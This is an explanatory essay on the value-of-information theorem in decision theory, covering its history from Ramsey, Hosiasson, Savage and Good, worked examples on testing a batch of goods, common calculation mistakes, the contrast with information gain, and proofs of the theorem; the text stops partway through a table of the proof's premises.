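# The Value-of-Information Theorem and What It Implies About Information-Seeking Agents

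## What the theorem says and where it came from

The value-of-information theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. It concerns an agent that can look at something before choosing, without giving anything up. If the agent maximizes expected utility, it never expects to do worse by looking first, and it expects to do better whenever there is some chance that what it sees will change its choice. Philosophers mostly know the result as Good's theorem, after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. At least three people had a version before Good, the first about forty years earlier.

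In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew illustrates the theorem with an everyday choice. Someone can stay indoors or go out, and thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely.

| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay indoors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 |

The three kinds of weather are the *states*, the ways the world might be that the agent can't control. Staying in and going out are the *acts*, the agent's options. Each number in the table is a *utility*, how much the agent values the outcome of that act in that state. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability the agent gives each state. Going out has an expected utility of (14 + 6 + 1)/3 = 7 and staying in has 8, so a person who must choose now stays in.

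Suppose the person can first listen for rain on the roof. The two possible results, rain and no rain, form a *partition*, which is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If there is no rain, only sun and wind are left. The *conditional probability* of sun given no rain is the probability of sun and no rain together, 1/3, divided by the probability of no rain, 2/3, which gives 1/2. *Conditionalization* is the rule that an agent who learns something takes its old probabilities conditional on what it learned as its new probabilities. If the person follows this rule and hears no rain, they now value going out at (14 + 6)/2 = 10, so they go. If they hear rain, they stay in and get 8.

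Before listening, the person assigns probability 2/3 to the first result and 1/3 to the second. Listening and then choosing therefore has an expected utility of (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 8), or about 9.3, compared with 8 for choosing at once. The *value of information* is the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing now, which in this case is about 1.3. An *observation* is anything the agent can look at or test before choosing, with a set of possible results. Statisticians call this an "experiment".

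According to the theorem, the value of free information is never negative. An observation is *free information* if it costs nothing and does not change the available acts, their payoffs or the state of the world. In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow summarize the theorem as the advice to look before you leap if looking is free. They count lost time and missed opportunities as costs, along with money.

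### A puzzle about evidence

A puzzle about probability led people to prove this result, which can look too obvious to need a proof. In 1957 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer published a challenge to the logical conception of probability, which holds that a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, and that its value depends only on the meanings of the statements. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells Ayer's example of someone who is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another relative to that fact and many others that bear on the race. On the logical conception, both probabilities are correct, each for its own evidence, yet anyone would rather bet using the second. Ayer asked why, and thought the logical conception couldn't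 explain this.

Others had worried about this before Ayer. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad spent five pages on it in a 1914 book. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes put the problem more sharply, asking whether, if two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing".

### Four answers

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, wrote two manuscript pages titled "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", apparently as a reply to Keynes, who was also at Cambridge. Ramsey died in 1930 without publishing them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms came across them in the Cambridge archive in 1986, and they were published in 1990.

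According to Skyrms's reconstruction in *The Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey used the convexity of a curve to show that an agent expects to gain by finding out whether an unknown proposition is true. He then considered a harder case, in which the agent learns something that may change the proposition's probability without settling whether it is true. The agent still expects to gain, unless what it learns is irrelevant. Ramsey's setting is special because the agent can adjust its act continuously, like someone turning a dial, so even a small shift in probability calls for a slightly different act. Someone who can only stay in or go out will often do the same thing after learning a relevant fact.

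Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, published the first answer in January 1931. The title of her paper, "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?", is the question Ayer raised about 25 years later. Her example was a playing card lying face down. If we know only that it came from a full pack, we give a probability of 3/13 that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king). Then we notice a mark on its back, and we know that only one in five of the marked cards is a court card. We have reason to use either figure, but we find the second more satisfying.

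Hosiasson answers by considering a long run of bets, which Torsell illustrates with a bag of coins. Red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.3, and the average probability across the bag is 0.5. If there are no other colors, 40% of the coins must be red. Someone bets 1 at even odds on each of 100 flips. A bettor who cannot see the colors has no reason to prefer heads or tails, and breaks even by always betting on heads if 50 flips land heads and 50 land tails. If the bettor can see the colors, they bet on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones. The 40 red flips then bring 32 wins and 8 losses, and the 60 blue flips bring 42 wins and 18 losses, for a total gain of 48.

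Those are actual winnings, but they depend on the frequencies of the coins' results exactly matching their probabilities. Hosiasson saw no necessary connection between probabilities and frequencies, so she gave a second argument that compares the two bettors' *expected* gains. She still assumed that the frequency of each description (here, each color) equals its probability. Torsell doubts that she needed this assumption, since the probabilities of the descriptions do not appear in her equations.

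Torsell considers Good's result more general than Hosiasson's, because Hosiasson worked with one highly structured problem of repeated bets. Pettigrew credits her with something stronger than the theorem, namely that a more informative observation is worth at least as much as a less informative one. Both judgments seem defensible. Her decision problem is narrow, but she uses it to compare a coarser description with a finer one, and having no observation is the coarsest case. The Gestapo murdered her in Vilnius in 1942. Torsell found no earlier work that explicitly discussed her paper's connection with Good's argument.

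The statistician Leonard Savage approached the theorem differently. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), he sought a theory of what a person should observe before deciding, as a step toward the design of experiments. He reasoned that an observation turns a list of acts into a longer list of plans, each of which assigns an act to every possible result. Some plans assign the same act to every result, so the person is "free to ignore the observation", and the best plan cannot be worse than the best act. This is probably the quickest way to see why the theorem holds.

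Savage illustrated the idea with a shopper who can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes. The grapes are poor with probability 1/4, fair with probability 1/2 and excellent with probability 1/4. Without more information, the shopper does best to buy one pound, which is worth 1 "utile", Savage's unit of utility. The grocer then offers a taste, which can leave any of five impressions. With four possible purchases for each impression, there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 plans. The best plan is to buy nothing on the worst impression, one pound on the next two, two pounds on the fourth and three on the best. It is worth about 1.26 utiles, so the taste is worth about 0.26, and the shopper should be willing to pay up to that much for it. Knowing the quality for certain would raise the value of the decision to 2 utiles.

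Good's note "On the Principle of Total Evidence" took up Ayer's question directly. According to a footnote in the proceedings of the conference where Ayer spoke, the astronomer Ernst Öpik claimed to have a formal argument that more information raises the expected gain, but Torsell could find no published proof. Good gave one for any finite set of acts and hypotheses and any free observation with finitely many results. He worked within Savage's theory, where probabilities are one agent's degrees of belief, so he answered Ayer's question without defending the conception of probability that had prompted it. Good made no great claim to originality in the mathematics. He thought he had added a link between the rule of maximizing expected utility and the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had stated and which requires using all the evidence you have when working out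 a probability. By Good's count, "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science" had missed the connection.

Good saw a gap between Carnap's principle, which is about evidence the agent already has, and the theorem, which is about whether to gather more. He replied that we can treat our present evidence as a kind of record. Consulting the record is itself an observation, and as long as the cost is negligible, it is worth continuing until the record is exhausted.

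That reply works, but its reason is practical. Bets and other choices go better, in expectation, on fuller evidence. Hosiasson had already conceded that an answer in terms of gains is an answer about knowledge only from a pragmatist's point of view. Showing that more evidence makes for better *beliefs*, whatever one does with them, requires a different theorem. Pettigrew credits one to the philosopher Graham Oddie, who showed in 1997 that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's probabilities.

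### Two claims that resemble the theorem

The theorem concerns expected value, so a better-informed choice can still turn out worse. Suppose the person listening for rain hears none and goes out, but the day is windy. Going out brings 6 when staying in would have brought 8, so the person ends up 2 worse off despite having learned something true and reasoned soundly from it. Listening still raises the expected value because a sunny day, which was as likely beforehand as a windy one, brings a gain of 6, and on a rainy day listening makes no difference.

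The expectation is also the agent's own. A neighbor who already knows that it is windy can predict that listening will do harm, without contradicting the theorem. Ahmed and Salow make a similar point about a free racing tip: the tip might mislead, and listening is better only according to what the bettor believed beforehand. This matters when judging an agent from outside, because an agent that trusts a bad tipster far too much will expect to gain from the tips but may lose money on them year after year.

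The theorem is about knowledge as a means to better decisions, and it does not show that rational agents want knowledge for its own sake. Skyrms grants at the start that knowledge may also be an end in itself, but sets that idea aside. The table above assigns no utility to knowing the weather. If a sunny outing were worth 9 instead of 14, a person who hears no rain would expect (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5 from going out and would stay in, just as after hearing rain. Listening would then be worth exactly zero, and the theorem would give no reason to listen or not to. An agent that seeks out facts on which none of its decisions depend must have some other motive, such as curiosity, and an agent with no curiosity can still satisfy the theorem.

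### Questions for anyone applying the theorem

The theorem's conditions are easy to overlook because its conclusion sounds like common sense. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists act-state independence (choosing an act neither changes the state of the world nor is evidence about it), dynamic consistency (roughly, the agent will later choose as it now plans to), and a technical condition on the agent's initial probabilities. Skyrms points out that the agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on the result and then pick the best act.

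Take a firm that has to decide whether to ship a batch of goods that may be faulty, and that could test the batch first. These are the questions it faces, roughly in the order in which it would meet them:

1. What is the test worth, given what the firm believes and what it stands to gain or lose?
2. Why can that value not be negative if the test is free?
3. Is the test really free, and does it leave the goods, the options and the payoffs as they were?
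4. Will the firm update by conditionalization on the result?
5. What if the test leaves it more confident about the batch, without making anything certain?
6. Does the firm maximize expected utility, or does it follow some other rule, such as giving extra weight to the worst case?
7. If two tests are on offer, when is one better than the other for every decision the firm might face?
8. If testing costs money, how much of it should the firm buy?
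9. Does an agent that passes all these checks have a *drive to acquire knowledge*, a standing tendency to seek information across many situations and to pay for it?
10. If the agent is an AI system, can its designers use the theorem to make it ask before acting, and do existing systems in fact seek the information their decisions need?

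## Calculating what an observation is worth

The firm with the batch of goods can ship it or hold it back. The batch is faulty with probability 0.2. Shipping pays 100 if the batch is sound and loses 200 if it is faulty, and holding it back pays 0. To find out what a test of the batch would be worth, the firm can work through seven steps:

1. List the acts, the states and the payoff of each act in each state.
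2. Find the best act now, and note its expected utility.
3. List the possible results of the observation and the probability of each.
4. For each result, work out the probabilities of the states conditional on it.
5. For each result, find the best act under those new probabilities.
6. Average the expected utilities of these best acts, weighting each by the probability of its result.
7. Subtract the figure from step 2.

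Raiffa and Schlaifer developed this method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) worked out how much a construction company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. Dong, Hu and colleagues cite both works in *Value of Information* (2026), which uses the method to decide when an AI assistant should ask its user a question.

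In symbols, the value of an observation is

V = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) max<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | r) u(d, s) − max<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) u(d, s)

Here *s* is a state, *d* is an act, *r* is a possible result of the observation, and u(d, s) is the utility of the act in that state. P(s) is the probability the agent currently gives the state, P(r) is the probability of the result, and P(s | r) is the probability of the state given that result. Σ<sub>s</sub> and Σ<sub>r</sub> are sums over all states and all results, and max<sub>d</sub> is the largest value of what follows over all acts.

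*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calls the part before the minus sign the benchmark and the part after it the baseline. In the benchmark, max<sub>d</sub> comes after the sum over results because the agent picks an act separately for each result. If it came before the sum, the agent would have to pick one act for all results, and the two parts would always be equal.

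### Testing the batch

Shipping now is worth (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 200) = 40. Holding back is worth less, so the firm would ship, and the figure for step 2 is 40.

A perfect test passes every sound batch and fails every faulty one. With probability 0.8 the batch passes, and the firm ships it and gets 100. With probability 0.2 it fails, and the firm holds it back and gets 0. The average payoff is 80, so the test is worth 80 − 40 = 40.

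Now suppose the test is right 90% of the time, for sound and faulty batches alike. The probability that a batch is sound and passes is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that it is faulty and passes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so it passes with probability 0.74. A batch that passes is faulty with probability 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. A batch that fails is faulty with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The firm ships after a pass, which is worth about 91.9, and holds back after a fail, which is worth 0. The average is (0.74 × 91.9) + (0.26 × 0) = 68, so the test is worth 28.

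A test that is right 60% of the time also shifts the probabilities, but by less:

| Test | Result | Probability of result | Probability of a fault, given result | Expected utility of shipping | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Pass | 0.74 | 0.03 | 91.9 | Ship |
| 90% | Fail | 0.26 | 0.69 | −107.7 | Hold back |
| 60% | Pass | 0.56 | 0.14 | 57.1 | Ship |
| 60% | Fail | 0.44 | 0.27 | 18.2 | Ship |

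With the 60% test, shipping is still the better act after a fail. The average is (0.56 × 57.1) + (0.44 × 18.2) = 40, the same as without testing, so the test is worth exactly 0.

The same steps work for any accuracy *a* of at least one half. (A test that is wrong more often on sound batches than on faulty ones needs two numbers.) Multiply the probability of each result by the expected utility of shipping after it:

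- Pass: (0.8*a* × 100) − (0.2(1 − *a*) × 200) = 120*a* − 40
- Fail: (0.8(1 − *a*) × 100) − (0.2*a* × 200) = 80 − 120*a*

The two figures add up to 40 at any accuracy. The second is positive when *a* is below 2/3, so the firm ships even after a fail and the test is worth nothing. Above 2/3, the second figure is negative, so the firm holds back after a fail and gets 0 instead. The decision is then worth 120*a* − 40. Subtracting the 40 the firm would expect without the test leaves a test value of 120*a* − 80, which rises by 1.2 with each extra percentage point of accuracy.

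The firm's decision rule gives the same threshold. Shipping is the better act as long as the probability of a fault is below 1/3. The firm will act on a fail only if it raises that probability from 0.2 to more than 1/3, and a test with an accuracy of 2/3 or less can't do that.

### An observation has to be able to change the act

A test has value only if some possible result would change the act, and neither result of the 60% test would. Pettigrew states the condition more exactly. The value is above zero if the agent gives a nonzero probability to a result after which the act it would otherwise have chosen is no longer among the best. The exact wording matters when acts tie. At an accuracy of exactly 2/3, a fail leaves shipping and holding back both worth 0, so the firm might switch to holding the batch back but would gain nothing by it.

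*Revelation Control* (2026) states that extra information can help predict the state and still have zero value for a particular menu of acts. Changing the menu can therefore change the information's value. Suppose the firm could also sell the batch to a discount dealer, who pays 25 whether or not it is faulty. Without a test, shipping is still best, at 40. But after a fail on the 60% test, shipping is worth only 18.2, so selling to the dealer for 25 is better. With the test, the decision is now worth (0.56 × 57.1) + (0.44 × 25) = 43, so adding the dealer raises the test's value from zero to 3.

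A careful calculation is therefore most likely to go wrong at step 1. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give an example in which useful information appears to be worthless. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination is 40 binary digits long, and someone offers to reveal the first 20. Those digits have no bearing on which number is the secret, so a calculation that lists only the possible secrets as states gives them a value of zero. Yet they cut the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the calculation has to account for the computation required, and that the digits have a value once it does. The error was in the original list of states, which left out the work of opening the safe, and not in the subtraction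 in step 7.

### The value of perfect information as a ceiling

The 40 that the firm would gain from a perfect test is its *value of perfect information*, an idea that *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits to Raiffa and Schlaifer. No test of the batch can be worth more. That makes it a useful first calculation, because it needs only the payoffs and the present probabilities. If a laboratory charges 50 for a test, the firm can refuse without asking how accurate the test is. (This treats utility as proportional to money. What to buy when several tests are on sale, each at a price, is a harder problem.)

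Health researchers use the same ceiling to decide which studies to fund. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) estimate that halving air pollution from transport would prevent 375 strokes a year, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800. Suppose an authority will adopt a policy with this effect only if it expects to prevent more than 500. With an estimate of 375, it does nothing. If it learned that the true number was 300, it would still do nothing, so it would gain nothing from knowing. If it learned that the number was 700, it would adopt the policy and gain 200, the excess over 500. The value of perfect information is the average of these gains, many of them zero, over all the numbers the authority thinks possible.

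Jackson and colleagues also distinguish two smaller quantities. One is the value of learning a single input exactly, such as the share of pollution that comes from transport. The other is the value of a particular study with a given sample size, which corresponds to the firm's 90% test.

### Common mistakes

People often keep the present act fixed throughout the calculation, forgetting to choose again after each result. With the 90% test, a firm that ships whatever the result gets (0.74 × 91.9) − (0.26 × 107.7) = 40, so the test seems to be worth nothing. The sign of this mistake is that every test, even the perfect one, comes out at zero. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) separates the reasoning into two parts. If the agent keeps its old decision after every result, its expected loss stays the same, so any improvement has to come from choosing again.

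The opposite mistake is to follow the test automatically. If the firm holds back after every fail on the 60% test, its probability-weighted payoffs are 32 from a pass and 0 from a fail, so the test seems to be worth 32 − 40 = −8. A negative value for a free test means that someone assumed a response to a result without checking that it was the best one. A value above the ceiling usually comes from using the wrong baseline. For example, comparing the 68 from the 90% test with the 0 from holding back gives a value of 68, but even a perfect test is worth only 40.

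It is also tempting to judge an observation by the result that happened to come. These are the four things that can happen with the 90% test, with the firm's gain compared to shipping untested:

| Batch | Result | Probability | Gain from having tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 0.72 | 0 |
| Faulty | Pass | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sound | Fail | 0.08 | −100 |
| Faulty | Fail | 0.18 | 200 |

The average gain is (0.18 × 200) − (0.08 × 100) = 28, the value we already had. In 74% of cases the batch passes and the firm ships it, as it would have without the test. In another 8% the firm holds back a sound batch and loses a sale worth 100. The test visibly pays for itself in only the remaining 18%. A manager who reviewed tests one at a time would call most of them useless and some of them harmful, but would be wrong to cancel them, because a test's value is its average gain over all possible results,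 which is fixed before anyone runs it.

Looking back can still help to identify data that had an unexpectedly large effect. Parsons and Bao (2018), in *The Value of Information in Retrospect*, calculate the expected gain once the data are in, and show that its average over all possible data equals the value calculated beforehand. For the firm, the gain is 0 after a pass and about 107.7 after a fail, so the average is 0.26 × 107.7, or about 28. Parsons and Bao divide the later figure by the earlier one to measure how influential the data were compared with what was expected. In a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the observation for 1951 was more than two and a half times as influential as expected. A ratio like that is a reason to check the data or the model, but it doesn't mean that the decision to collect the data was better than it had seemed.

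### Less uncertainty is not the same as more value

The last mistake is to treat an observation's value as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by *entropy*, which for a set of probabilities *p* is −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, in units called bits. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when two possibilities are equally likely. An observation's *information gain* is the amount by which the agent expects it to reduce entropy. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces this way of measuring experiments to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who took the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

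The firm's present uncertainty about the batch is 0.72 bits. The 90% test reduces it by 0.36 bits on average, and the 60% test by about 0.02. That second figure is small, but it is above zero, while the value of the 60% test is exactly zero. (A fail on the 60% test actually raises the entropy, to 0.85 bits, because it brings the probability of a fault closer to one half. The fall after a pass outweighs this.)

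A simple way to catch the mistake is to change the payoffs and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a faulty batch would lose the firm 350 instead of 200. Shipping now is then worth only 10. After a fail on the 60% test, shipping has a negative expected utility, so the firm would hold the batch back. The decision with the test is worth 20, so the test is worth 10. The test's accuracy and information gain are the same as before, so any measure that uses only probabilities gives the same result in both cases.

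Information gain can also rank observations wrongly. Tuisov proves that choosing the observation with the highest gain can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. To illustrate his construction with one set of numbers, suppose an agent has to guess how two coins have landed. The first is fair, and a wrong guess means a loss of 1. The second lands heads only one time in ten, and a wrong guess means a loss of 100. Looking at the first coin yields 1 bit and reduces the expected loss by 0.5, while looking at the second yields 0.47 bits and reduces it by 10. An agent that follows information gain looks at the first coin and gets a twentieth of the value it would have gotten from looking at the second.

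Tuisov shows that value and information gain are equal in one kind of problem, where the agent's act is to announce probabilities and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A forecaster scored this way should seek information for its own sake. In other problems, as long as losses are limited, an observation that yields very little information can't be worth much. Tuisov's upper limit on its value is the largest possible loss multiplied by the square root of half the information gain, with the gain in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.693). The most the firm can lose by choosing wrongly is 200, so the 60% test could be worth at most about 16. The test is worth nothing, so this limit is loose, but the firm can calculate it without steps 4 to 6.

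Information gain remains popular, probably because it doesn't require anyone to put a number on the payoffs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to train a language model to ask clarifying questions, rewarding the model when an answer makes the user's true goal more probable. This raised the success rate of AI agents on retail and airline tasks, so information gain can be a workable substitute when most of the missing details matter to the task. Dong and colleagues object that such methods ignore the stakes. In one of their experiments, an AI agent must identify either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a patient's disease, for a reward of 10. An agent equally unsure in both cases would have the same entropy to reduce, but ten times as much to gain from asking about the patient.

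## Proving that free information never lowers expected utility

Every correct calculation for the batch of goods gave the test a value of zero or more. Good's proof shows that this must be true for any test accuracy, payoffs and starting probabilities. A graph gives the same result and also shows how large the value is. Savage's argument about plans reaches it with almost no mathematics.

### Good's proof

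Let N be the expected utility of choosing now and L the expected utility of looking first. As before, *s* is a state, *d* an act and *r* a result. P(s and r) is the probability that the state is *s* and the observation gives *r*. Let *b* be the act that is best now, or any one of them if several tie. In this notation, the proof that Torsell sets out from Good's note runs as follows:

1. N = max<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) u(d, s)
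2. N = max<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>r</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s and r) u(d, s)
3. L = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) max<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | r) u(d, s)
4. L = Σ<sub>r</sub> max<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s and r) u(d, s)
5. For every r, max<sub>d</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s and r) u(d, s) ≥ Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s and r) u(b, s)
6. L ≥ N

Line 1 says what choosing now is worth. For the firm, that is the larger of 40 (ship) and 0 (hold back).

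Line 2 splits the probability of each state by test result. With the 90% test, the 0.8 probability of a sound batch splits into 0.72 (sound and passes) and 0.08 (sound and fails), and the 0.2 probability of a faulty batch splits into 0.02 (faulty and passes) and 0.18 (faulty and fails). The 40 from shipping therefore splits into (0.72 × 100) − (0.02 × 200) = 68 from batches that pass and (0.08 × 100) − (0.18 × 200) = −28 from batches that fail.

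Line 3 gives the value of looking first if the firm picks the best act after each result. For the 90% test, this value is 68, as before.

Line 4 moves P(r) inside the maximum. This is allowed because P(r) is never negative and is the same for every act, so multiplying by it can't put a worse act ahead of a better one. And P(r) times P(s | r) is just P(s and r). Lines 2 and 4 now contain exactly the same terms, which for the 90% test are the four numbers in the first two rows here:

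| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 68 | −28 | 40 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 68 | 0 | 68 |

A firm that chooses now has to take a whole row, and the best row adds up to 40, while a firm that tests first can take the best entry in each column, for a total of 68. Skyrms points out that the two formulas differ only in the order of two operations. Line 2 adds over results and then takes the maximum, while line 4 takes the maximum and then adds.

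In line 5, the best entry in each column is at least as large as the entry for *b*, since *b* is one of the acts in that column. For the firm, *b* is shipping, so the comparisons are 68 ≥ 68 and 0 ≥ −28. Adding them gives line 6, which in this case is 68 ≥ 40. Good's lemma for this step is that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums. The lemma holds for a table of any size, with any numbers.

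Ahmed and Salow explain the lemma with an analogy to taxes. Suppose a government wants the highest total net income, and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each region the regime that suits it best. The regional scheme can't do worse, because every region does at least as well as it would under any single national regime, and everyone lives in exactly one region. Regions correspond to results, and a region's population corresponds to the probability of a result.

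The step also works when the agent will make further choices later. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) applies it to an agent with a history of observations, replacing the utility of an act with the value of that act followed by the best continuation. Its proof fixes one act and shows that choosing the best act given more of the history is worth at least as much in expectation. This holds for any fixed act, including the one that was best given less of the history.

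### The same result from a graph

Ramsey's manuscript contains a drawing that leads to a different proof, which Skyrms later generalized. For the firm, the expected utility of each act is a straight line when plotted against the probability of a fault, *p*. Shipping is worth 100 − 300*p*, so its line falls from 100 at *p* = 0 to −200 at *p* = 1, passing through 40 at the firm's present probability of 0.2 and crossing zero at 1/3. The line for holding back is flat at 0.

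The firm always picks the higher line, so the expected utility of its best act follows the upper edge of the two. This edge falls from 100 to 0 as the fault probability rises from 0 to 1/3, then stays flat. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always *convex*, meaning that a straight line joining two points on it (a chord) never runs below it. Acts whose lines don't reach the edge make no difference. In a similar drawing by Savage, only three of the five available acts reach the edge, so the person can ignore the other two.

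The proof also needs the *martingale property*, which is that the present probability of a fault equals the expected value of its probability after an observation. For example, the 90% test moves the probability from 0.2 to about 0.03 with probability 0.74 and to about 0.69 with probability 0.26, and the weighted average is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.2. The property holds for any agent that conditionalizes on the result r, because P(r) times P(fault | r) is P(fault and r), and summing this over all possible results gives P(fault).

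The 90% test can lead to two points on the edge, one at 0.03, where the edge is 91.9 high, and one at 0.69, where its height is 0. At 0.2, the chord between these points is 68 high, the weighted average of their heights. The edge is only 40 high there, and the gap of 28 is the value of the test. This gap can't be negative because a chord never runs below a convex edge. For any number of results, the same conclusion follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. With three or more states, planes replace the lines, and both parts of the argument still hold.

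The 60% test moves the probability to 0.14 or 0.27. Both are to the left of the kink, where the edge is straight, so the chord lies on the edge. With no gap between them, the test is worth nothing. The graph also shows why the test became worth 3 when the firm could sell to a discount dealer for 25. That option adds a flat line at 25, which meets the shipping line at 1/4, creating a new kink between 0.14 and 0.27.

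A perfect test moves the probability to 0 or 1, so its chord joins the two ends of the edge. Savage shows that no observation can add more than the gap between this chord and the edge. At the firm's present probability the gap is 40, the same maximum calculated earlier. The gap would be widest, about 67, at the kink, because a firm that gives a fault probability 1/3 has no reason to prefer either act. It shrinks to zero as the firm approaches certainty either way.

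In Ramsey's drawing the edge is a smooth curve, because his agent can adjust its act continuously. He argued that the second derivative is positive everywhere, so no part of the curve is straight. An exercise in Savage gives a numerical example. An agent sets a dial to a number *x* and receives 1 − (1 + *x*)<sup>2</sup> in one state and 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> in the other. If the two states are equally likely, the best setting is 0, which is worth 0. Suppose an observation will move the probability of the first state to 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances. The agent will then set the dial to −0.2 or 0.2 respectively, and either setting is worth 0.04. This gain is small, but the firm would have gained nothing from a shift that left it on the same side of its kink.

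The graph argument relies only on convexity and on the average of the possible new probabilities equaling the current probability, so it works whatever caused the probabilities to change. Skyrms uses this to extend the theorem to experiences that don't make anything certain.

### The plan that ignores the result

With two acts and two results, the firm has four plans:

- Ship whatever happens: 40
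- Ship after a pass, hold back after a fail: 68
- Hold back after a pass, ship after a fail: −28
- Hold back whatever happens: 0

Without the test, the agent can choose only the first and last plans. The test adds the other two and removes none, so the best plan can't be worth less than the best act, as Savage argued.

A firm that tests the batch doesn't have to commit itself to the best plan. It will choose when the result arrives, using the probabilities it has then, so the proof still has to connect that choice with the best plan. Pettigrew does this with the *sure-thing principle*, one of Savage's axioms of rational preference. In Savage's example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Republican was, so he should buy even though he doesn't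 know who will win.

Whether the batch passes or fails, the firm will regard the act it then picks as at least as good as shipping, which it would have chosen without the test. So by the principle, it should rate testing at least as highly as shipping now. Expected utility obeys the principle because the expected utility of an act is the average of its expected utilities after each result. Some other decision rules violate the principle, so an agent that follows one of them can't rely on this argument.

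### When the gain is more than zero

In the table of rows and columns, the value of the test is the sum of the gaps between each column's best entry and its entry for shipping, here 0 + 28. No gap can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every gap is zero. Pettigrew's condition for a positive value therefore also works in reverse. If the act that is best now is still among the best after every result with nonzero probability, the observation is worth nothing. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves both directions.

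If several acts are tied for best now, it doesn't matter which of them we check, because the total is the same for each. Suppose the firm thought a fault had probability 1/3, so that shipping and holding back were both worth 0. With the 60% test, shipping would be better after a pass and holding back better after a fail. Neither act would be best after both results, and the test would be worth about 13. Any test that can change the probability has some value to a firm that is indifferent between the two acts.

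Looser versions of the condition fail in some cases. Skyrms writes that the inequality is strict if the maximum is not the same for every result. Taken literally, that would give the 60% test a positive value, since its column maxima are 32 after a pass and 8 after a fail. But shipping achieves both maxima, which add up to the 40 the firm already had. Torsell comes closer, saying that the inequality is strict unless the set of best acts is identical for every result. The test that is right exactly two-thirds of the time is a counterexample, because a tie after a fail makes the sets differ, yet the test has no value.

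On the graph, the condition holds when every probability the agent might end up with lies on one straight stretch of the edge, including its ends. Savage calls such an observation irrelevant to the decision at hand. He calls an observation "utterly irrelevant" if each result has the same probability in every state, as it would if the firm tested the batch by tossing a coin. Everyone would agree that the coin toss is useless, whatever their probabilities and options. They might disagree about the 60% test, which is worthless to a firm that starts with a probability of 0.2 and has two options, but not to one that starts at 1/3 or knows a dealer.

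### What the proof assumes

The algebra is sound, so if a free look ever lowers an agent's expected utility, one of the premises must be false. Most of the premises enter at line 3. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, objects that this line does not follow from Savage's decision theory and calls it "a hand-wavy shortcut". Line 1 applies the ordinary rule for valuing an act. Line 3 is supposed to give the value of looking, which is also an act, but it averages over later choices using the agent's current probabilities.

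That complaint seems fair for the proof as Good wrote it, though the line can be defended for a case like the firm's. Schwarz's reconstruction needs two further conditions. Each possible answer must have the same probability whether or not the agent looks. And when an answer is true, an act must have the same probability of bringing a given payoff whether or not the agent has learned that answer. An ordinary test of a batch meets both conditions. Schwarz adds that on some versions of decision theory even choosing *without* looking needs an extra assumption, because the agent's disposition to pick a certain act may be connected with the state.

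The conditional probabilities in line 3 are both the opinions that will determine the firm's choice after each result and the weights with which the firm values that choice today. Pettigrew notes that theorists have defined the value of an observation either as what the agent now expects from its later choice or as what it now expects its later self to expect from that choice. For an agent that conditionalizes, the definitions agree if the agent always learns which member of a partition is true, but they can differ if it doesn't.

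This table lists the premises, the lines where they enter, and what each one means for the firm.

| Premise | Where it enters | What it means for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Looking costs nothing | Line 3 subtracts no cost | The laboratory charges no fee, and the delay loses no sales |
| The same acts are available afterwards | The maximum in line 3 covers the same acts as in line 1 | The buyer will still take the batch |
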